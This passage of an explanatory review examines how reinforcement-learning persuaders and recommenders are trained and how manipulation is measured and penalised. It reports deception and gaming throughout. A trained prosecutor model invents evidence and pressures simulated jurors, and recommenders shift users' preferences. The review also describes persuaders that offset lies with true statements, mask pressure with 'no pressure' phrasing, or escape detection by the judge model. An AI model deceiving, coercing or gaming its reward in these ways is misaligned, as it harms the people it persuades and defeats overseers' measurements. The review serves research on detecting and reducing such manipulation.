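| Felt pressure | The listener's report of feeling pressured | The report one turn earlier | Use influence that the listener doesn't notice |

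### False beliefs

False beliefs have the clearest standard, because the facts are the same whoever judges them. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, propose a score called *belief misalignment*. They list the facts that matter in a conversation and code each as true (1) or false (0). A language model then estimates, from the dialogue and the listener's private information, how likely the listener thinks each fact is. If $\phi$ is the list of facts, and $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs before and after the persuader's $n$ utterances, the score is

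$$R_{\text{misalignment}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big).$$

The double bars add up the listener's errors over all the facts.

Suppose a seller wants a buyer to view a house that has no garage. The buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each of five features, and the seller's hints raise the belief in a garage to 0.9. The buyer's total error grows by 0.4 over four utterances, for a score of 0.1 per utterance.

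The seller can lower this score without correcting the lie. If the seller truthfully mentions a garden, the buyer's belief in it rises from 0.5 to 0.9. This removes 0.4 of error, which offsets the error from the lie and brings the score back to zero. Spreading the original conversation over eight utterances would also halve the score. A designer could prevent both by adding up only the increases in error and not dividing by the number of utterances.

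Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive the persuader was in 60 simulated dialogues from four tasks, including a charity appeal. The ratings had a correlation of 0.788 with belief misalignment, 0.738 with how far beliefs moved in either direction, and 0.672 with the share of statements that a language model labeled deceptive. With only 60 dialogues, the difference of 0.05 between the first two correlations could easily be due to chance.

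The charity appeals had the highest average misalignment of the four tasks but the second-lowest share of deceptive statements. Persuaders may have misled listeners through emphasis and omission, which a check of individual statements would miss. The estimates of listeners' beliefs could also be less accurate for this task.

To reduce deception, Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the house-viewing task, using several rewards and two main families of reinforcement learning. The first, KTO, learns from examples marked as good or bad. The second is policy-gradient methods such as *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy.

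| Version of the model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, task reward and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, low misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The PPO version had 78 percent less misalignment than the instruction-tuned model and 74 percent less than the model it started from. The task reward fell by about a quarter, although Abdulhai and colleagues say the improvement came without a significant sacrifice in task performance.

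Something in the KTO training itself, rather than honesty, may have caused that fall, since the version trained only to raise the task reward also scored 0.40. Supervised training on filtered dialogues removed a good part of the misalignment with no measurable loss of performance. It's therefore hard to tell from these results how many viewings a seller loses by being honest.

The measure also works only where someone knows the facts. A designer can check a listener's beliefs about a charity's spending against the facts, but can't check the conviction "I ought to give" this way. A persuader can change that conviction without changing any factual belief.

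### Altered preferences

A recommender system, a program that chooses which articles or videos to show people, can gain by making its users easier to please if it is trained for long-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that predicts how a recommender would change its users' preferences and penalises the distance from a chosen reference for acceptable change.

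The prediction comes from records of what users saw and what they chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history, and an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices turns this estimate into a prediction of the next choice. Training adjusts the network so that its predicted choices better match the real ones. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the program simulates the user's choice from the items the recommender would show, adds that choice to the history, and repeats.

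Carroll and colleagues use two references. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is how the user's preferences would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random, which they call *natural preference shifts*. The distance from a reference is

$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t^{\top} u_t - x_t^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right],$$

where $x_t$ describes the item that the user chose, $u_t$ the user's preferences at that time, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ the reference preferences. If a video is worth 0.9 to a user after weeks with the recommender, and would have been worth 0.2 under the reference preferences, it adds 0.7 to the distance.

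In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues give equal weight to an item's value under the current, initial and natural preferences. This amounts to subtracting a third of each distance from engagement. Writing $r$, $r_0$ and $r_{\text{nat}}$ for the three values,

$$r - \tfrac13(r - r_0) - \tfrac13(r - r_{\text{nat}}) = \tfrac13\left(r + r_0 + r_{\text{nat}}\right).$$

The penalty was tested on simulated users, whose true preferences could be observed. The table shows the total value of the chosen items, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

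| Preferences used to judge the items | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the recommender led users to enjoy items that had zero or negative value by their original standards. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

These figures come from training and testing with exact knowledge of how preferences change. The penalty worked almost as well when the recommender learned from the predictive model instead. For the recommender without a penalty, the model overestimated how much the items were worth by users' initial preferences, giving 1.28 when the true value was −0.08. It still ranked the recommenders with and without the penalty correctly. Because Carroll and colleagues set up the simulation so that changing preferences would increase the recommender's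 reward, the results don't show how much real recommenders change preferences.

A charity persuader would need a reference other than a random recommender. The nearest equivalent is probably how the listener's views would have changed without the conversation, or after reading a neutral fact sheet. PersuasionForGood has no data on either, because every listener in it talked to a persuader. A designer would have to recruit a comparison group and ask both groups the same questions some weeks later.

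The distance also covers only the items people choose to include. A persuader could win a donation by making the listener despise every other charity, and a measure based on the value of this one donation would miss the damage.

A more basic problem is that the initial-preference measure also counts the change the persuader set out to achieve. If a listener values giving a dollar at −0.2 before the conversation and 0.5 afterwards, the distance is 0.7, and all of it is intended. Carroll and colleagues warn that blindly minimising the distance from initial preferences would produce a system that tries to keep people as they are. For a persuader, that would mean never persuading anyone who was unwilling at the start.

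### Earlier or later preferences?

If a listener objects to a change beforehand and welcomes it afterwards, the designer has to choose which judgement counts. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the MDP to represent this choice. In a *dynamic reward* MDP, each action can change the person's *cognitive state* $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

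One of their examples is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100. Once he has seen them he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and rates each further exposure at +100. The best policy depends on which Bob does the scoring:

- **Bob at each moment.** The program loses 100 points on the first exposure and gains 100 on each later one. Over three steps it comes out 100 points ahead, so it converts him.
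- **Bob at the end.** The program converts him even if it has only one step, because the converted Bob approves of that step too.
- **Bob at the start.** The program leaves him alone. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind.

A program judged by people's initial preferences can also push them away from those preferences. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A program that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however miserable he becomes. Judging the program by how his preferences would have changed naturally doesn't help, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone.

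Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives. Each either permits influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. They also point out that a different story with the same numbers can reverse our intuitions. Most people would want the program to persuade Bob to leave a town in the path of a wildfire, even if he resented it at first and was grateful only later. The two cases are mathematically identical, so the designer has to make the moral judgement.

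The most cautious of the eight objectives requires *unambiguous desirability*. The program may act only if every version of the person that it could bring about, including the present one, would rate the result at least as highly as if the program had done nothing:

$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \ge \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta,$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ by the standards of state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of inaction. This protects Bob from the conspiracy theories. It would also leave a resident in a burning town if the resident wrongly believed that the fire would miss it, because the cognitive state includes beliefs, and the present resident rates leaving as a mistake.

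A designer could avoid this result by separating beliefs from aims. The resident wants to live both before and after the conversation, and would want to leave if they knew where the fire was heading, so correcting the false belief serves an aim they already have. By the same test, it is acceptable to tell a generous listener how to donate, but not to persuade a listener who knows the facts and prefers to keep the money, unless the designer is willing to say that this preference should change. Separating beliefs from aims is itself a moral choice, and it will sometimes be hard because people's beliefs about a charity often depend on whether they want to give.

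### Removing the incentive instead of adding a penalty

Another approach leaves the listener's state out of the reward calculation, so that the designer doesn't have to say which preferences are good. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to exploit, as political beliefs may be. They train a program with a reward that counts only the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part.

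If $Z$ is the delicate state and $\bar a$ is a default action, the program scores an action $a$ by

$$U(a, Z_{\bar a}),$$

the reward that would follow if $Z$ developed as it would have under the default, while everything else responded to $a$. The designer can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted policy, by assuming a rule for how the state normally develops, or by freezing the state at its present value.

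Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a program rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks it. An ordinary program pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A program using the path-specific calculation computes its reward as if the person stays in the way whatever the program does, so a push gains nothing and the program goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the program takes the short way, because it plans from the new situation.

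The path-specific objective neither rewards nor penalizes the program for causing a delicate change, so the method is safe only if unintended changes are mostly harmless. In a simulated recommender, the objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences.

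Persuasion is a hard case for this method because almost all of the reward depends on changing the listener's mind. If a designer treats everything in the listener's mind as delicate, the method calculates reward as if that mind were unaffected, so a credibility appeal, a threat and a greeting all earn the same. Only practical help, such as a working donation link, would still score better than doing nothing.

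The designer therefore has to treat only some parts of the listener's state as delicate. In an invented example, an appeal combining facts with reproach gets 50 percent of listeners to donate, but would get only 30 percent if their guilt stayed at its normal level. A second appeal gives clearer facts without reproach and gets 40 percent. Ordinary training selects the first appeal. If guilt is treated as delicate, the first appeal scores 30 and the second 40, so training selects the second.

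The 30 percent would be very hard to measure in practice, because an accurate description of a hungry child both informs and upsets people, and no experiment can deliver the information while holding the feeling fixed. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone can't generally identify path-specific effects, although a simulation can calculate them. The simulation would need a separate variable for guilt, but a language model playing a listener has only its instructions and the transcript.

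### Felt pressure

A designer could also ask the listener directly. The training method in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* already puts three yes-or-no questions to a simulated listener after every turn, and "yes" is always good news for the persuader. An appendix gives a more general formula that would allow questions with the opposite meaning:

$$r_t = \frac{\sigma_1\Delta_1 + \dots + \sigma_K\Delta_K}{2K}.$$

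Here $\Delta_k$ is the change in the score for question $k$ (the probability of "yes" minus that of "no") since the last turn, and $\sigma_k$ is $+1$ for a favourable question and $-1$ for an unfavourable one. If a question about feeling pressured were included, the persuader would lose reward when its score rose and gain reward when it fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that this could penalise manipulative pressure directly, but none of their experiments includes it.

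Because a listener can report pressure immediately, such a term could also discourage pressing on the last turn, unlike a penalty for retractions during the conversation. In the two-turn example, informing would become the better last move if the term deducted more than 0.3 points for each press.

The published form of the term would probably be too weak, though. Suppose a designer adds a fourth question, about pressure, and the listener's answer goes from a certain "no" to a certain "yes". That answer's score rises by 2, so the persuader loses $2/(2 \times 4) = 0.25$ points, or 0.125 after multiplying by the process weight of 0.5. If the pressure produces the only acceptance in a group of four conversations, that conversation's advantage is 2.31 higher than the others', as calculated earlier. The penalty is about a twentieth of that difference, so training would still reinforce the pressure.

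The formula also bases reward on changes, so a rise in pressure and a later fall cancel out. A persuader could press hard in the middle of a conversation, reassure the listener at the end, and receive no net penalty. Penalizing the level of pressure on every turn would prevent this, and giving the penalty its own weight would let the designer make it large enough to affect the persuader's behavior.

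Even a strong penalty would cover only pressure that the listener notices and reports. Flattery may work without feeling like pressure. A persuader could also learn to say "no pressure, of course" before each demand, if that phrase makes the simulated listener report no pressure. If the listener is a language model, its report may not match what a person would feel in the same conversation.

#### Penalising coercive moves

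*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes persuaders trained with a related penalty, based on what the persuader says instead of what the listener feels. The experiment used trial records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a simulated juror, using a fixed list of evidence. The reward was the increase in the juror's probability of convicting.

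With that reward alone, the prosecutor became much more convincing but much less honest. A 4-billion-parameter prosecutor raised the belief of a stubborn juror, who started at 10 percent, by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutor also pressed the juror to change their mind more often, with phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief".

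Wei and colleagues then had a language model check each trial for 11 unacceptable strategies and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. Four of these strategies distort the facts, such as giving false information, and seven are coercive, such as making threats. The table shows the changes over 200 training steps for two sizes of prosecutor. Some prosecutors were first trained to imitate acceptable arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini.

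| Prosecutor | Unacceptable strategies per trial | Juror's average change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, penalty only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| 8 billion parameters, penalty only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| 4 billion parameters, imitation first | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| 8 billion parameters, imitation first | −60.5% | +48.5% |

The penalty made the prosecutor considerably less persuasive. Training on belief change alone had raised the average change in the juror's belief by about 76 percent for the smaller model and 132 percent for the larger, although those runs used a different prompt. Training the prosecutor to imitate acceptable arguments beforehand recovered some of the loss, especially for the larger model, presumably because it provided examples of persuasive moves the prosecutor would otherwise have had to discover.

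Coercion fell more than distortion, perhaps partly because of how the penalty is counted. The judge marks each strategy as present or absent in the whole trial, so the first invented claim lowers the reward by 0.3 and later ones have no further effect. A prosecutor that cuts its invented claims from six to two therefore gets no extra reward. Penalizing each invented claim separately would reward the prosecutor for each one it removes.

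Another reason may be that the prosecutor doesn't always identify its own false claims. Wei and colleagues found that it sometimes judged them to be true even when asked outside the trial. Training it to detect them brought its accuracy close to perfect, but the reward still favoured making false claims, and the number of unacceptable strategies it used hardly changed.

The same language model played the juror, supplied the penalty and counted the unacceptable strategies in the test. A prosecutor could therefore have learned forms of coercion that this model doesn't label as coercive, and this would have appeared as an improvement in the test results. People could check the model's labels before training to confirm that it recognises ordinary coercion, but they would have to read the trained prosecutor's speeches to find new kinds.

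## Do policies trained on simulated listeners work on people?

Most of the persuaders described so far trained on simulated listeners, because reinforcement learning needs more conversations than people can easily supply. In *Reinforcement Learning of Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue Policies using Framing* (2014), Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues trained a camera-selling program on 10,000 simulated conversations. Their recordings of human salespeople average ten minutes, so 10,000 real conversations would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. Simulation also lets a program make its early mistakes without hurting anyone. But the program learns what works on the simulator, so it also learns any errors in the simulator.

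Zeng and colleagues use a Mistral language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, as the listener in all 1,000 simulated training conversations and in the tests. In their sample conversation, two of the listener's four replies could have come from a fundraiser. It suggests that the two of them "make a real impact together", and later proposes a donation of two dollars, adding that the money could feed five children for a month. It never raises a doubt. A persuader trained on such listeners learns little about the 46 percent of people in PersuasionForGood who gave nothing.

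Zeng and colleagues conclude that simulation helps their policy generalise to unfamiliar behaviour. However, they didn't train a version without the simulated conversations, so they have no comparison to support this. They acknowledge that the simulator may be biased or unrealistic.

### A camera seller meets real customers

Hiraoka and colleagues built a simulated customer from recordings of 34 role-played conversations between 3 experienced salespeople and 19 customers. Each salesperson tried to sell camera A, one of five on offer. The simulator uses one statistical model to predict the type of the customer's next utterance, such as a question or an answer, and another to predict whether the customer now believes that a given camera has the feature they care about most. Both predictions depend on the salesperson's latest move, the customer's previous state and the camera the customer preferred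 at the start.

The program chose among 13 actions. Six used *framing*, which means describing a camera in emotionally charged words, and the other seven were neutral moves such as asking a question. The reward on each turn was an average,

$$r_t = \frac{\mathrm{Sat}_t + \mathrm{PS}_t + N_t}{3},$$

where $\mathrm{Sat}$ is the customer's estimated satisfaction, $\mathrm{PS}$ is the estimated success of the sale, and $N$ measures how closely the sequence of moves resembles human conversation. Including satisfaction was meant to make the program serve the customer as well as the shop.

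Hiraoka and colleagues trained one policy with all 13 actions, including framing, and another with only the seven neutral ones. In 1,000 simulated conversations each, both received clearly higher rewards than random choice. Most of the improvement came from satisfaction, and only the policy with framing led to more camera sales than random choice.

Thirteen people then each talked to four sellers: one for each of the two trained policies, one that chose actions at random, and one whose actions a researcher picked. A hidden assistant classified what the customer said, then turned the chosen action into speech by selecting from six retrieved sentences. The policy with framing again beat random choice and scored about as well as the researcher. The neutral policy, which had done well in simulation, scored about the same as random choice.

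The simulation had overstated satisfaction and understated sales, especially for the policy with framing. Hiraoka and colleagues attribute these errors to the small collection of recordings and to applying a model of finished conversations to every turn. The choice of features probably contributed too, because the satisfaction estimate depended only on how often the seller asked questions and how often it made offers or promises. A program can raise such a score by changing how many questions it asks, whether or not customers like being asked.

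With 13 customers, a single sale changes the success rate by 8 percentage points, so this experiment alone would be weak evidence. But Hiraoka, Neubig and colleagues found the same pattern with 13 users, most of them new, in *Evaluation of a Fully Automatic Cooperative Persuasive Dialogue System*. They trained this version on 60,000 simulated conversations and ran it by text, without the hidden assistant. Its classifier recognised the type of a customer's utterance only about 69 percent of the time, but the policy with framing still came close to the human choices, while the neutral policy did not. Training in simulation can therefore produce a policy that works on people, but in both studies another policy that did well in simulation did not work on people.

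SPA, a program that chooses arguments using a formal model of argumentation, machine learning and Markov optimisation, also succeeded with people. In two field experiments with more than 100 participants, it persuaded significantly more people than a baseline program and did no worse than human persuaders. The comparison with human persuaders is less conclusive, because an experiment with about 50 people in each group, for example, could easily miss a gap of 20 percentage points.

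### Wildfire residents, simulated and human

Zhang and colleagues tested the same persuaders on simulated listeners and on people. Their wildfire program, DiPS, learned from records of human operators talking to experimenters, who played recorded lines as the residents. The comparison therefore tests whether a simulation can rank persuaders correctly, not whether it can train them.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini played both the operator and the resident. DiPS chose among five personas, each with its own example exchanges. The experiment compared it with two other operators, one using GPT-4o-mini with a plain prompt and the other adding sample sentences from successful operators. In the second experiment, people chose a character to play, talked to all three operators in random order and reported whether each had convinced them. The third experiment, discussed below, returned to simulation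 with new prompts.

| Operator | First simulation | People playing residents | Revised simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 22 of 27 (81%) | 42 of 54 (78%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Prompt with sample sentences | 21 of 27 (78%) | 35 of 54 (65%) | 39 of 50 (78%) |
| DiPS | 17 of 27 (63%) | 44 of 54 (81%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |

DiPS ranked last in the first simulation but first with people. Zhang and colleagues report human success rates of 79 percent for DiPS and 74 percent for the plain prompt. These figures average the success rates for nine characters, so Bob, whom participants played three times, counts as much as Lindsay, whom they played 15 times. When every conversation counts equally, DiPS leads by two conversations out of 54. Bob accounts for that entire lead, since DiPS persuaded him all three times and the plain prompt persuaded him once. In the other 51 conversations, each method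 succeeded 41 times.

On the five characters that were not in DiPS's training data, DiPS and the plain prompt each succeeded in 24 of 28 conversations. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues describe DiPS as the most persuasive method on residents it never trained on, but the overall figure they give, 79 percent, includes the characters from its training data.

The slides also attribute the reversal to the simulator, on the grounds that language models don't resist as people do. This explanation is plausible because the operators used the same prompts in both experiments. The simulated residents also had instructions to agree once the operator addressed their concerns, and not to keep asking for details.

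But the reversal could also be due to chance. DiPS trailed the plain prompt by 19 points in simulation and led by 4 with people, a change of 22 points that is only about 1.6 times its standard error. The mix of characters also differed, because each simulated resident appeared equally often while participants chose their own roles. Success was measured differently too, since annotators judged the simulated transcripts while participants reported their own decisions.

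#### Changing the residents and the operator together

For the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the simulated residents firmer requirements, based on their observations of people. Ross, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, now needed a definite transport plan before he would agree. Bob, who was busy working, needed an explicit comparison of the danger of staying and the downside of leaving his desk. With these changes, DiPS ranked first, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that unrealistic simulations can hide the benefits of adapting to the listener.

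However, they also improved DiPS. Its new prompt described the chosen strategy and included information about residents' likely concerns, which the original prompt lacked. They also tested a version that, like the original DiPS, selected a persona and retrieved matching examples, but didn't describe the strategy in its prompt. This version persuaded 84 percent of the revised residents according to the detailed results, or 80 percent according to the summary, compared with 88 percent for the plain prompt. So more realistic residents alone did not put DiPS ahead, although the gap was much smaller than in the first simulation.

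The full version again leads by two conversations, this time out of 50. Zhang and colleagues haven't yet tested the revised operators on people.

#### People who leave the script

All three operators were less persuasive when participants did something unexpected, which may be the most useful result of the human experiment. They persuaded between 77 and 84 percent of participants who followed the expected scenario, but between 47 and 60 percent of those who made new demands or otherwise departed from it. Tests with simulated residents were unlikely to reveal this weakness, because the residents were prompted to raise only the concerns listed in their profile.

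The language-model operators persuaded 9 of 18 people playing Ross. Human operators in the earlier recordings persuaded him 27 of 29 times, but in those recordings experimenters played Ross using a fixed set of recorded lines. In one of the language-model operators' failed conversations, the participant playing Ross asks for a rescue vehicle. The operator replies that the rescue units are overwhelmed and that he must evacuate on his own, although his passengers use walkers and wheelchairs. A policy that only chooses a style of persuasion can't solve this problem, because the operator also needs to know which vehicles are available and be able to send one.

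### When a language model decides who agreed

Simulated conversations also need a judge to decide whether the persuader succeeded. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and checked its judgments against those of human annotators on 90 conversations. The two agreed 72 percent of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42. Kappa was highest for DiPS (0.67) and lowest for the plain prompt (0.22). The model rated 56 percent of conversations successful and the annotators 68 percent, but both ranked the three operators in the same order.

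When the model and the human annotator disagreed, the human may sometimes have been wrong. In one conversation, Mary, the resident who can't drive, agrees to wait by the door for a van that should arrive within 20 minutes. The annotator labeled this a success, and the model labeled it "maybe". The model's label better fits the written instructions that both received. They count an agreement to wait for promised help as "maybe" because the resident's escape depends on whether the help arrives before the fire.

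Such a rule can also distort training. If waiting for a van never counts as success, a policy isn't rewarded for offering a van to residents who can't leave any other way. For the third experiment, Zhang and colleagues shortened the judge's instructions, and its agreement with a human judge rose to about 90 percent.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) similarly found that GPT-5.1 was slightly less likely than human users to say that a customer-service program had completed the task. But it rated the quality of the conversation much higher than they did, particularly how human the program seemed and whether the user would want to use it again. If a designer uses a model's ratings to penalize a program for annoying or pressuring people, the penalty could therefore be too small.

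### How far do simulated listeners differ from people?

Zhou and colleagues had 451 people carry out 165 customer-service tasks, such as returning an order or changing a flight, and compared them with 31 simulated users. The same program assisted both, and it succeeded 63.6 percent of the time with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users.

The simulated users made the work easier because they tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely became angry when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its turns, compared with 15 percent for people, and wrote a short reply in 1 percent, compared with 29 percent for people. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76 out of 100, while different groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. In a small test, telling a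 simulator how people differ from it made some of its habits more human but lowered its total score from 71 to 65.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also finds large differences between 24 simulators and real users, here on coding and writing tasks. Pairing simulators with complementary habits partly reduces these differences. But a customer seeking a refund already wants the program to succeed, and these tasks don't measure whether an argument changes the listener's mind, which persuasion depends on.

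#### Judging arguments that changed someone's mind

Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had changed the poster's view. Eight language models played the poster and decided whether each reply had persuaded them.

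The models agreed only slightly with the real posters. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini, which played Zhang and colleagues' residents in the first experiment, to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Some of the disagreement may come from posters ignoring good replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted 84 percent of the replies that had worked but also 75 percent of those that had not, while GLM-4.7 rejected most replies of both kinds.

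These figures allow a rough estimate of what a policy could learn from such listeners. Suppose the listener model accepts a fraction $p$ of the arguments that would persuade a person and a fraction $q$ of those that would not. If its errors don't depend on the strategy, a real difference $\Delta$ between two strategies shrinks to

$$\Delta_{\text{sim}} = (p - q)\,\Delta.$$

Because exactly half of the replies had worked, $p - q$ equals Cohen's kappa. A real difference of 20 percentage points would shrink to 3.6 points with GPT-5.5 as the listener and to 1.6 points with GPT-4o-mini. Running more simulated conversations could still reveal a difference this small. But if the listener model were biased towards the weaker strategy by more than those few points, training would select that strategy.

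Chen and colleagues found that models gave more weight to credibility and less to emotional appeals than people did. Only about 60 of the replies relied on emotion alone, so the size of the bias against emotional appeals is uncertain. Replies that brought in new material were more persuasive to people but less persuasive to the models. A charity persuader trained on these simulated listeners would probably use too many credibility appeals and repeat too much of what the listener had already said.

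Testing a policy such as the one trained with PROBE-RPO on several listener models is weaker evidence that it works on people than it seems, because the models in this experiment agreed with each other considerably more than with people. All eight models also became harder to persuade when asked to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, so the same model could accept an argument as the listener and reject it as the judge.

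#### Watching beliefs change during a conversation

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued against people's initial view of a claim, and they reported their agreement with the claim after each of its messages. Moore and colleagues sorted the reports of 84 people into groups. Of these people, 44 barely changed their views, while the other 40 shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. Measuring agreement when the shift was largest would therefore overstate the final effect.

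Among 32 of the participants, beliefs moved less when the persuader relied more on authority, and a collection of 750 debates showed the same association. The persuader wasn't choosing its style at random, so neither result proves that appeals to authority backfire. But together with Chen and colleagues' finding, they are a reason to distrust a simulation that favours credibility.

Moore and colleagues also built a simulated listener with explicit beliefs. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention might support the claim that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each message into points, a *Bayesian network* (a model of how beliefs affect one another) updates the probabilities of the beliefs, and a language model writes the reply. On a scale from 0 to 1, a naive persuader moved an ordinary language-model listener 0.076 towards the persuader's position,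 but moved the listener with explicit beliefs 0.069 away from it. The choice of simulator also changed how leading language models ranked as persuaders.

When another language model rated how human the conversations seemed, the new listener scored 81 out of 100, real people 80 and the ordinary simulator 65. These scores are encouraging, but a listener can sound human without responding to persuasion strategies as people do. A better test of a simulator for training a persuader is whether it predicts which strategies will work on new people.

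### What a convincing test needs

A test on people must first give listeners a decision with real consequences. Someone playing Mary loses nothing by agreeing to evacuate in a role-play, and may agree simply to finish the task. A charity experiment can solve this by letting listeners keep whatever they don't donate, as PersuasionForGood did. Researchers can't create a real fire, but they could ask residents of high-risk areas to do something useful now, such as packing an emergency bag or signing up for alerts, and check whether they do.

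Researchers should also assign each listener to just one persuader at random, because someone who has just agreed to leave would have to pretend to be undecided when the next persuader calls. Randomizing the order of the calls spreads this problem evenly among the persuaders but doesn't remove it. The most informative comparison is with the same language model given a plain, carefully written prompt, since a trained policy is only worth having if it does better than that. Both should have access to the same facts and tools.

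Experiments would need much larger groups than the studies so far have used. If the true success rates were 79 and 74 percent, an experiment would need about 1,100 people per persuader for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Simulation can eliminate weak policies first, so that fewer need testing on people. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing programs broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. They also advise testing a simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it.

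Finally, the researchers need to follow up after the conversation. A month later, they could check how much money the charity has kept and ask whether the donors are still happy with their decision. The virtual coach for smokers came closer to this than most persuasion programs, since its test used random assignment and involved people's own habits, but it relied on smokers' reports of their effort. The success rate should include everyone assigned to each persuader, even those who left halfway through. Otherwise a pushy program could improve its rate by driving away the people it was failing to persuade.
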